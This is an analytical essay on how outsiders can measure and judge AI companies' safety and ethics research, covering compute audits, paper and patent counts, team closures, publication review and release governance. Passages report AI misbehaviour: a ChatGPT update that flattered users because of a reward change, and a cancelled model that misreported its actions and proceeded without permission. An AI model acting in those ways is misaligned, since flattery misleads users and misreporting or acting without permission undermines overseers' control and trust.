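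Readers can also ask companies for examples of their non-capability projects. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 such projects every two weeks, picked at random in proportion to the compute each one uses. If a tenth of the compute in this category really belonged to capability work, the chance that a sample of 30 would miss all of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The check works only if somebody can recognise a capability project from its description, which a manager may have written to disguise it.

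Dean and Larsen think that additional auditing measures could limit a check's error to about 6% when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of compute, the error would be tolerable for a limit on capability research, which takes about two thirds of compute in their example. But it would be larger than the 4% that goes to research with minimal effects on capabilities. A system that works well for verifying a slowdown could therefore fail to show whether a company had doubled its safety research or abandoned it.

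### How a true figure can mislead

The simplest way for a company to raise its safety budget is to relabel part of its product budget. For example, it can reclassify a team that reduces invented citations in a legal assistant as a safety team without changing the team's members or work. Anyone who follows a company's spending over several years should therefore ask it to recalculate earlier figures whenever its definitions change. If safety's reported share rises from 5% to 12% after a change in definition, but the earlier figure is 11% when recalculated, the share has grown by only one percentage point.

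The timing of a measurement can change the figure almost as much. Suppose a company's research normally uses 100 units of compute a week, including 5 for safety. Just before a launch, training has finished and capability research needs only 60 units, while safety tests take 12. Safety's share is then 12 out of 72, or 17%. During the next large training run, capability research might use 150 units and safety 5, making safety's share 3%. OpenAI spent its two-week pause strengthening its research systems and attacking them to find weaknesses, so a count from those two weeks would probably have shown a much higher share than usual. Averaging over a full year avoids this problem, as does measuring a week that someone outside the company picks at random afterwards.

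Dean and Larsen worry that once companies have a target for compute, managers will adjust their work to meet it without anyone explicitly lying. For example, a capability team might pay to generate training data with another company's models. That work would not count toward its own company's compute, so safety's share would rise. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing this. A company later found to be doing it would then at least be embarrassed, and might have broken the law.

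Safety spending can also grow while its share of the total falls. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If safety's share of that expense had halved over that year, the money for safety compute would still have doubled. Whether this would be good news depends on the research. A team that studies how chatbots affect children needs enough money for its study, however many chips the company buys. A team that searches new models for hidden goals has to keep up with the capability researchers who build them, so a halved share should worry a board even if the team's budget is larger than ever.

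## Measuring what a company publishes and uses

Outsiders can count what a company publishes even if they can't see what it spends. Papers are public, dated and list their authors, so a journalist can compare two companies without requesting anything from either. Patents give some evidence of what research a company uses, because they often list earlier work that the invention builds on.

A count of papers shows which subjects a company's researchers work on and are free to discuss. It can also show that a company has dropped a subject or never started on it. It is a poor measure of spending, because a paper based on forty interviews counts the same as one that required retraining a large model dozens of times.

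### How to make a count

The analyst first chooses the companies, the years and the source of papers. Databases of journal and conference papers cover thousands of firms but miss much of what companies post on their own websites. The analyst then defines which research counts and sorts the papers, usually with a program because there are too many to read. Somebody still has to read a random sample to estimate how often the program was wrong.

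Analysts have to decide how to count papers that a company's staff wrote with outside researchers. If one of a paper's ten authors works at Google, the analyst can credit Google with a whole paper or a tenth of one. Counting whole papers makes a company look much more productive if its staff each contribute a little to many university projects. As with spending, the last step is to divide by a total, in this case the number of papers the company published on all subjects, because large companies publish more of everything.

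### Companies and universities from 2010 to 2022

Ahmed and colleagues made the largest count, which they revised in January 2026. They started with 1,771 firms that held at least one US patent in a class covering AI methods. They collected the 679,919 peer-reviewed papers these firms published on any subject from 2010 to 2022, and about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities in computer science.

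Two programs trained on 7,355 labelled examples identified the responsible AI papers. The examples of responsible AI came from the field's three main conferences, including FAccT. One program scored a paper's abstract, and the other scored its title and venue (the name of the journal or conference). The abstract score counted for 70% of the final score and the title and venue score for 30%, and a paper needed more than 50% to qualify. A paper that scored 60% on its abstract and 20% on its title and venue would get 48% and not qualify.

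Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 papers by hand and found that the programs had labelled 92.4% of them correctly. That figure offers limited reassurance because responsible AI papers are rare. If they made up 2.5% of a sample, a program that never used the label would be right 97.5% of the time. Two other methods gave the same pattern, which is more reassuring. One searched for over 170 keywords suggested by eight experts, and the other used a Google language model given fewer than 50 labelled examples. Keywords alone find too many papers, because "fairness" also matches research on sharing Wi-Fi capacity.

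Of the 519 firms that had published any AI paper, 34.5% had published at least one on responsible AI. Many firms publish very little, so the other 65.5% have not necessarily neglected the subject. If one AI paper in 40 is about responsible AI, a firm with ten AI papers has a 78% chance of having none on the subject, and a firm with 100 has an 8% chance.

Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of the 100 firms and 100 universities with the most AI papers is therefore better evidence. Relative to their other AI research, the firms published less research on responsible AI than the universities did, and the gap was about as large when highly cited papers counted for more. But IBM, Google and Microsoft matched elite universities, so the average is weak evidence about any one company.

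Companies also increased their presence in AI research generally, but not in responsible AI. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten general AI conferences, but stayed between about 20% and 23% at the three responsible AI conferences. More than 250 firms took part in each general conference, compared with 33, 28 and 6 at the responsible AI conferences. Comparing the number of firms is less fair than comparing shares, because the responsible AI conferences published only 851 papers in total in those years and the general ones published 63,526.

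The papers companies did publish were influential. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors. Google contributed to ten of the 50 and Microsoft to nine.

Companies also covered fewer subjects. Ahmed and colleagues compared 391 abstracts written entirely by company researchers with 10,408 written entirely by university researchers. Companies wrote more about explainable AI, which tries to show why a model gave a particular answer, and about technical ways to make models fairer. They wrote less about human rights, AI's environmental costs, moral questions, accountability and effects on society. Both groups gave similar attention to privacy. At general AI conferences, companies and universities worked on much the same subjects, so companies' interests aren't narrower across all AI research.

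This is roughly what commercial incentives would produce. A bank may have to explain to a customer why it refused a loan, so it will pay for a model whose decisions it can explain. It has much less use for a paper on whether anyone should score borrowers this way.

### Whether patents cite the research

Ahmed and colleagues then searched over 32 million citations of papers in US patents. They found that 246 patents cited 88 responsible AI papers with company authors, and 983 patents cited 396 with university authors. Patents cited far more of the other AI papers, 7,532 from companies and 15,236 from universities. They conclude that companies make limited use of responsible AI research in their inventions.

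The difference partly reflects how few responsible AI papers there are to cite. Ahmed and colleagues' charts include a reference line at one responsible AI paper for every 40 other AI papers. At that ratio, if patents cited both kinds equally often, they would have cited about 188 responsible AI papers from companies and 381 from universities. The actual number is slightly higher than expected for universities and about half the expected number for companies. Companies may well publish fewer than one responsible AI paper for every 40 others, which would explain some of their shortfall. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence that inventors ignore this research in particular.

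A separate search of 141,770 AI patents found citations to only three responsible AI papers from companies and 17 from universities, compared with 1,438 company papers and 1,949 university papers on other AI topics. But the patents end in 2018, the first year for which the study has papers from the responsible AI conferences, so inventors had hardly any of this research to cite.

Patents can also miss research that companies use. Inventors don't have to cite everything that helped them, patents take years to be granted, and nobody can patent a decision not to build something. IBM gave away a toolkit with over 70 measures of fairness, which a count of patents would not capture. Patents can overstate use too, since a company can patent a method for detecting bias and never put it in a product.

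IBM, Microsoft and Google published the most responsible AI research, and their patents also cited it most. This fits the argument that a company needs its own researchers in order to use other people's findings. But all three are very large companies with many patents of every kind, which could explain much of the pattern.

The study's data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and this is its main limitation for judging today's companies. It also leaves out papers without peer review and posts on company websites, where frontier companies publish much of their work.

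### Counts of more recent research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap by adding papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites to data from OpenAlex. The addition was necessary because OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

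Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This seems to contradict Ahmed and colleagues, but the two studies counted different research. Strauss and colleagues' category includes testing models and training them to follow their developers' intentions, and companies do a lot of both. Research on ethics and bias still came mostly from universities. The five companies are also unusually active in research. So the finding that companies publish proportionally less than universities seems to hold for ethics research but not for safety research at leading companies.

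Strauss and colleagues also checked whether companies study what happens after people start using a product, by searching titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in use, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". The table gives the results for six of their eight topics, with percentages calculated from the paper's totals for all generative AI research.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
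|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, but only about a third as large a share to misinformation. This is further evidence that companies mostly study the errors that hurt their own customers. The numbers are small, though, so a handful of papers could change some of the rows. None of the papers on behaviour, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

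All eight topics together accounted for 67 company papers, or 4%, and 217 university papers, or 6%. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, wrongly treats it as a share of safety papers when it claims that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs address only pre-release concerns. By the same counting method, the companies had only about 240 safety papers. If all 67 were among them, they would make up more than a quarter.

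The keywords also show only roughly whether a paper is about a model before or after its release. A paper that mentions hospitals may describe a test on a model that no hospital has used, and a study of real conversations may contain none of the keywords. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the papers on testing more closely. The models classified only 15% to 35% of them as dealing substantially with problems after release, but left many unclassified. The share was about the same for companies and universities. Universities may neglect these problems because, unlike companies, they can't see how people use the products.

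Citation totals are especially sensitive to missing papers. The data left out one OpenAI paper on training with human ratings that had about 13,000 citations. This omission reduced OpenAI's total by about two-fifths, to 17,709.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is a smaller count that covers research up to the end of 2025. It includes 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications list. A Google model estimated from the title alone whether each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke fitted a curve over time to the share of each company's items that were about safety. Anthropic's share fell clearly, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise.

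Finke doubts that this measure reflects the companies' real priorities. A post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a list of papers, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap. Anthropic's share might also have fallen only because its capabilities staff had more to announce.

Readers of a reposted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a more serious problem. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. If a company published 10 safety posts and 10 other posts on its main site, and 20 more safety posts elsewhere, counting only the main site would put the safety share at 50% instead of 75%. Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. Until it exists, the first is not good evidence that Anthropic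 is doing less safety research.

A count with a narrower definition supports the opposite conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
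| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies in the index, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, had none. Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, though their share of its publications could still have fallen if its other publications grew even faster.

The list depends a lot on what its compilers thought was relevant. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into nine approaches. The index has only 56 from the same companies for all of 2023 and 2024. It also excludes papers on hallucinations, so a company could close its accuracy research team without lowering its total.

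The index does not grade research separately. Research papers are one of four indicators in its "Existential Safety" section, along with the company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally and its support for outside researchers. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The reviewers thought that none of the top three had an explicit safety strategy, and placed them above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The low grades therefore mostly reflect the reviewers' view that the companies lack a credible plan for controlling very powerful AI, so a company could do excellent research and still get a D.

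Seven experts reviewed the evidence and could weight the indicators as they liked, though not every expert graded every section. They relied mainly on public information and the companies' own survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute could not independently verify.

### What companies hold back and what they advertise

These counts all miss research that companies don't publish. The Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 private AI companies, each worth over $1 billion. They counted papers, peer-reviewed or not, whose first or corresponding author worked at the company. More than half of the companies had none. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

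The study did not count blog posts, which many AI companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. Nur Ahmed, who led the count of 1,771 firms, told the reporter that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies often get little in return for revealing an advance. In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models, and its competitors built products on it without paying.

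When a company keeps its capability research secret, safety's share of its published papers overstates safety's share of its research. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 40% of its papers but only 10% of its projects. A reader of Finke's count raised this problem, saying that frontier companies rarely publish their capability research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its papers but isn't evidence that it cares less about safety.

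Companies can also hold back accuracy, ethics and safety research, especially if the results are embarrassing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), and researchers needed several approvals. Researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which fits the report, although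 the laboratory was also moving from pure research to products at the time.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) describes a survey of the coalition's members in which 72% of independent AI researchers called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. The coalition campaigns for better access, so its members are probably more frustrated than most researchers. Even outsiders who get access may not be free to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public, because the companies worried about trade secrets.

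The counts can also be too high, because a company that wants to look responsible can split one study into three posts or publish a great deal just before legislators vote on a bill. As AI agents do more of the research and writing, adding papers will also get easier. An analyst can reduce the problem by treating posts about the same experiment as one item and by comparing several years. Better still, the analyst can ask the company for a list of all the accuracy, ethics and safety projects it finished in a year, with the reason for each one it didn't publish. If the company published every flattering result and few of the others, its papers are a poor guide to what it knows.

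### Evidence that a finding changed a product

A company can do good research, publish all of it and still ignore it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance on chatbots before it released the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. After withdrawing that version, the company admitted that "those efforts haven't yet become part of the deployment process", as the AI Disclosures Project points out. It also had no specific test for flattery before the release. Anyone judging OpenAI by its number of papers would have given it credit for this research, even though the research made no difference to users at the time.

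The most convincing evidence that research changed a product is a comparison of two versions that differ only in that change. For example, researchers might find that a hiring tool recommends 40% of qualified men and 28% of equally qualified women, a gap of 12 percentage points. The next version has a gap of 3 points, and the company credits the research. It should then test the new version with the fix switched off. If the gap is 11 points without the fix, the fix removed 8 of them. If the gap is 4 points, something else, such as better training data, caused most of the drop.

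Such a test isn't always possible, since a change made early in training can't be switched off afterwards, and retraining a large model without it may cost too much. The company can instead show dated records of the finding, the decision it led to and the release that included the change. If the company delayed a launch because a model failed its own researchers' test, that is strong evidence, because the company gave something up to act on the result. A new test on the launch checklist is weaker evidence, since managers may be free to ignore the result, and an announcement that research "informed" a product is hardly evidence at all.

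A board member could pick ten of the company's papers from two years ago at random and ask what the company changed because of each. Some should have led to no change, because a study may find no problem or produce nothing usable, and a research team whose every paper turned into a feature would probably be taking too few risks. But if all ten describe faults in the company's products and nobody can name a single change, the company has paid for research it isn't using.

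## Finding out how a company sets its research priorities

If nobody can name a product change that came from a company's research, it helps to find out who could have made one. Suppose two researchers at a frontier company want to study whether its chatbot agrees with users too readily. They need time, chips, permission to publish and somebody who will act on the result. The project can fail for lack of any one of these, even if nobody rejects it. If the chips arrive four months late, the researchers miss the release their study was meant to improve.

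The table shows how such a project moves through a typical large company. Titles differ between companies, and in a small one the chief executive may make every decision.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly goals | The chief executive and the heads of research and product | Whose bonus shrinks if the company misses its goal for this research? |
| Hiring | The team's manager, within a limit set higher up | How many approved posts are still empty, and how many people left last year? |
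| Compute | Research leaders who rank the jobs in the queue | How long do this team's jobs wait, compared with capability jobs? |
| Publication | Research managers, sometimes with lawyers and press officers | Which papers did they refuse or delay, and why? |
| Release | A head of product or the chief executive | Who can delay a release, and when did they last do it? |
| Oversight | The board | Does the head of this research ever meet directors without the chief executive? |

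### Goals, hiring and compute

Most of the evidence on how companies make the early decisions comes from interviews with staff. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at established technology companies, nearly all responsible for ethics as part of their jobs, and also did fieldwork. Yearly staff reviews rewarded revenue, launches and clicks, and these "ethics owners" kept discussing how to include some measure of ethics. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

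Metcalf and colleagues blamed three common industry beliefs for limiting what ethics staff could do. Companies trusted talented engineers to judge harms to people whose lives the engineers knew little about. They looked for technical solutions, such as checklists, to questions that have no final answer. They also assumed that ethics must not hurt profits. A project on flattery could fit all three beliefs if it produced a cheap test, but a project questioning whether the company should offer emotional support at all would fit none of them.

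*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews held in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered to do the work on top of their official jobs. Most described companies that acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The study left out people who did only research, so its results show more about whether companies use findings than about whether they pay for new ones.

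For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events in 2022. Co-workers were mostly friendly towards the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. One intern's job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down, and he never saw anyone find it. Another interviewee had heard that getting the chief executive to adopt a main company metric for ethics "would have just changed everything".

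The staff also took personal risks. Promotions depended on launches and metrics, so anyone who argued for a delay could damage their own career. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected that, if something went wrong, he would have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds. Reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made it harder to build the friendships that the work relied on.

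Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, but the people with the worst stories may also have been the least free to talk. The larger problem is that nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT and the boom that followed. Before the boom, companies had less money for AI research and much less to gain from releasing a model early.

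Newer research suggests that responsible AI jobs have become more formally established but have not gained much power. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Early studies mostly described volunteers who tested for bias when they noticed a problem. Later ones describe specialist jobs, regular tests and, at some companies, performance targets that include documenting a model's faults. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work less priority than the rest of AI development. Staff shortages are common, and start-ups support the work less than large companies do.

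The 120 papers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because researchers usually interviewed people whose projects had lost out, and most people think their department needs more money. Only three of the papers reported observing people at work in detail, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but that is unlikely to explain their unflattering conclusion. An interviewee in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery", much as people had said in 2019.

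The interviews contain much less about the queue for compute, which matters more at frontier companies than at most of the firms in these studies. Promising compute to a whole team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2023, doesn't settle which jobs run first. If a safety team is entitled to 5% of research compute, but managers suspend its jobs before big launches for four weeks in every twelve, the team gets only 3.3%. It also loses the weeks in which its findings could still affect the launch. A board member should therefore ask for waiting times as well as total compute. A log of jobs like the one Dean and Larsen propose could provide both.

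### When a company closes an ethics team

Companies have closed or merged several well-known ethics teams since 2020. The staff may lose their jobs or continue the same work in product teams. Moving can help, because many interviewees complained that product teams consulted them too late. But the researchers may then answer to a manager whose main goal is to launch on time.

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that reviewers had been given one day instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models less biased and more efficient. Colleagues said reviewers often approved papers at short notice. Gebru had set conditions for staying,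 and Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her. In February 2021, Google fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company.

The paper came out at the FAccT conference in March 2021, and two months later Google said it would double its AI ethics research staff to about 200. But a larger team doesn't help much if its members think they could lose their jobs for criticizing the company's main products. Many people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed in the following years cited Gebru's departure as evidence of that risk.

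Microsoft had about 30 people on its ethics and society team in 2020, according to the newsletter Platformer. In October 2022 it moved most of them to other parts of the company, and in March 2023 it laid off the remaining seven or so. Former members said that their job had been to turn Microsoft's principles into product designs, and that nobody was left to do it. Microsoft replied that it had added people responsible for its AI principles in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. Both accounts could be accurate, because Microsoft kept the office that wrote the rules but disbanded the team that had helped engineers apply them to new products.

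In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which had already shrunk in earlier layoffs. It moved most members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, and said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. The Future of Life Institute's counts of Meta's safety papers are too small to show whether the change helped or harmed research, and they leave out work on bias, which was a large part of what the old team did.

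OpenAI has made similar changes more recently. In 2025 it moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who worked on issues such as ChatGPT's personality and flattery, into the larger team that trains models after pretraining. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that this would bring the work closer to the development of its main models, which is a good reason to move work on a problem that arises in training. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and reassigned its six or seven members. Despite its name, the team mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so research lost less than the headlines suggested.

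An outsider can rarely tell from an announcement whether work has ended. It is more useful to ask who is now responsible for each of the old team's last ten projects, how much time that person spends on it and when the next result is due. If seven of the projects have no owner, the company has cut the research, even if every researcher still works there.

### Permission to publish

A company has good reasons to review papers before publication, because they may reveal private data, an unfixed security flaw or a method that rivals would copy. The review can also block results that are merely embarrassing.

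Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules, which scientists described to the Financial Times in 2025, could protect trade secrets or hide bad results. They included a six-month wait for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. Google said that it remained committed to publishing research. Six months of secrecy about a new training method does the public little harm and may protect a real investment, but the same delay in reporting a fault in a product leaves the people using it exposed. The scientists also said that managers held back unflattering comparisons. This is more worrying than the wait, because Google could not lose a trade secret by admitting that a rival's model scored higher.

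In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people close to the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was becoming an advocate for the company. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should study hard subjects but, as the leading builder of AI, should also take responsibility for solutions. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

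Kwon's position is reasonable for a policy department, but a research team that can describe a problem only when it also has a solution will publish late and will never report some problems. Still, most of the sources for both reports were anonymous, and neither company has said how many papers it refused to publish.

A company could easily report how often its reviewers approve flattering and unflattering studies for publication. Suppose its researchers finish 50 studies, of which 40 make its products look good and 10 make them look bad. Reviewers approve 38 of the 40 and 5 of the 10. Unflattering results then make up 20% of the research but only about 12% of the papers. Each refusal might have a plausible explanation, so a board member would notice the pattern only by comparing the two approval rates. Ideally, someone outside the company's press office would classify the studies.

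### The decision to release a product

The period just before a release is the last chance for research to protect users, and also the most expensive time to find a fault. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or worked closely with red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. In 11 cases the testing started after developers had built the software, and in 4 just before the release. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win because it would save trouble later. In another test, leaders ordered the team to stop after it broke into a weather prediction system.

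An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry at complying with safety rules, since regulators would probably punish only the worst. This is one person's account, and the study's participants were a young, mixed group with several university researchers and few people from large developers. Still, it shows why a company's statement that it tests every product means little on its own, since the tests could be thorough but come too late for anyone to want the results.

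*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI rules under which the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The same person is responsible for providing the resources for safeguards. The evaluation scored these rules at 75% for having a clear procedure for release decisions, but at 0% for having a risk committee of managers that meets regularly. The clear procedure lets outsiders know whom to hold responsible for a release. But if a safeguard isn't ready because the chief executive assigned too few people to it, the chief executive also decides whether to delay the release.

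### How a flattering ChatGPT passed its checks

OpenAI has described one release decision in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

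The fault came from training. OpenAI had added a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control. A simplified example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.6 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If user ratings have weight *w*, training favours flattery when

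0.6 + 0.8*w* > 0.7 + 0.6*w*,

that is, when *w* is above 0.5. Below that weight the ratings do no visible harm. A team could therefore add them, see good results, increase their weight a little and get a noticeably different model.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Evidence | What it showed | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mostly good results | Favoured release |
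| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Favoured release, and OpenAI gave this as its reason |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off | OpenAI overruled them |
| A specific test for flattery | OpenAI had none | None |
| Research on emotional reliance | Under way, but not part of the release checks | None |

The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the fault itself would probably produce a good result. The expert testers had the most useful evidence, but it was a vague impression, while the evidence against it was numerical. Ethics staff had described the same disadvantage to Ali and colleagues two years earlier. A finished test from the research on emotional reliance might have quantified the testers' impression.

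OpenAI also had a policy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published guidelines for model behavior had a whole section against flattery. So the company had a rule, researchers on a related subject and testers who noticed something, but it had not given any of them the power to stop the release.

The AI Disclosures Project argues that competition for customers made OpenAI release the update quickly despite conflicting results, but it also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers the episode an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about giving useful answers than about keeping people online. OpenAI's account fits Lambert's view of its motives, since nobody seems to have wanted a flattering model. But the account also shows that OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than experts' doubts. A company under less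 pressure could have taken another week to investigate those doubts.

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training, more safeguards for honesty and more control for users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account OpenAI published on 2 May. There, the company promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the model is an impression. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try new versions early.

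The promise to block releases was the most important one, because it changed whose view would prevail in a dispute about a release. The best evidence that OpenAI has kept it came in September 2026, when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI gave up something of value by cancelling it, because the model had improved in another respect.

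Both of those faults would have hurt paying customers, who let such models act on their computers. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a fault mainly harmed other people. Flattery has proved hard to remove, and PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, describes OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT disagree with users when it should.

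### Whether a company's legal structure changes its priorities

A company's chief executive answers to the board, which answers to the people who elect it. Anthropic has tried to use this structure to protect its mission. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance profit against other interests, and its voting rules determine who judges that balance.

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the general power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. When Anthropic sells shares to the public, its seven founders will jointly get a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders keep this control even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from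 Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. The share disappears if the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This partly protects a research budget from pressure by investors. If investors wanted Anthropic to close its Societal Impacts team and spend the money on sales, they could not elect a board to do it, because all the public shares combined carry at most 49.9% of the votes. They could still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock.

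The structure protects the budget much less against the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust is good for general governance but not for AI safety. Its four current members made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. They could ask why a safety team waited four months for chips, but they might depend on Anthropic's managers to tell them whether the answer made sense.

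The legal duty is also weaker than it sounds. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it is supposed to serve, and they must hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. A job applicant rejected by a biased model can't sue for a breach of this duty. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and a large investor could ask it to include research spending in that report.

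OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit foundation. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that a safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a release. This power is a more direct remedy for the decision that failed in April 2025 than a general duty to balance interests. Directors who meet occasionally can't examine every update, so the power's value depends on whether the committee hears in time about doubts like those the expert testers had.

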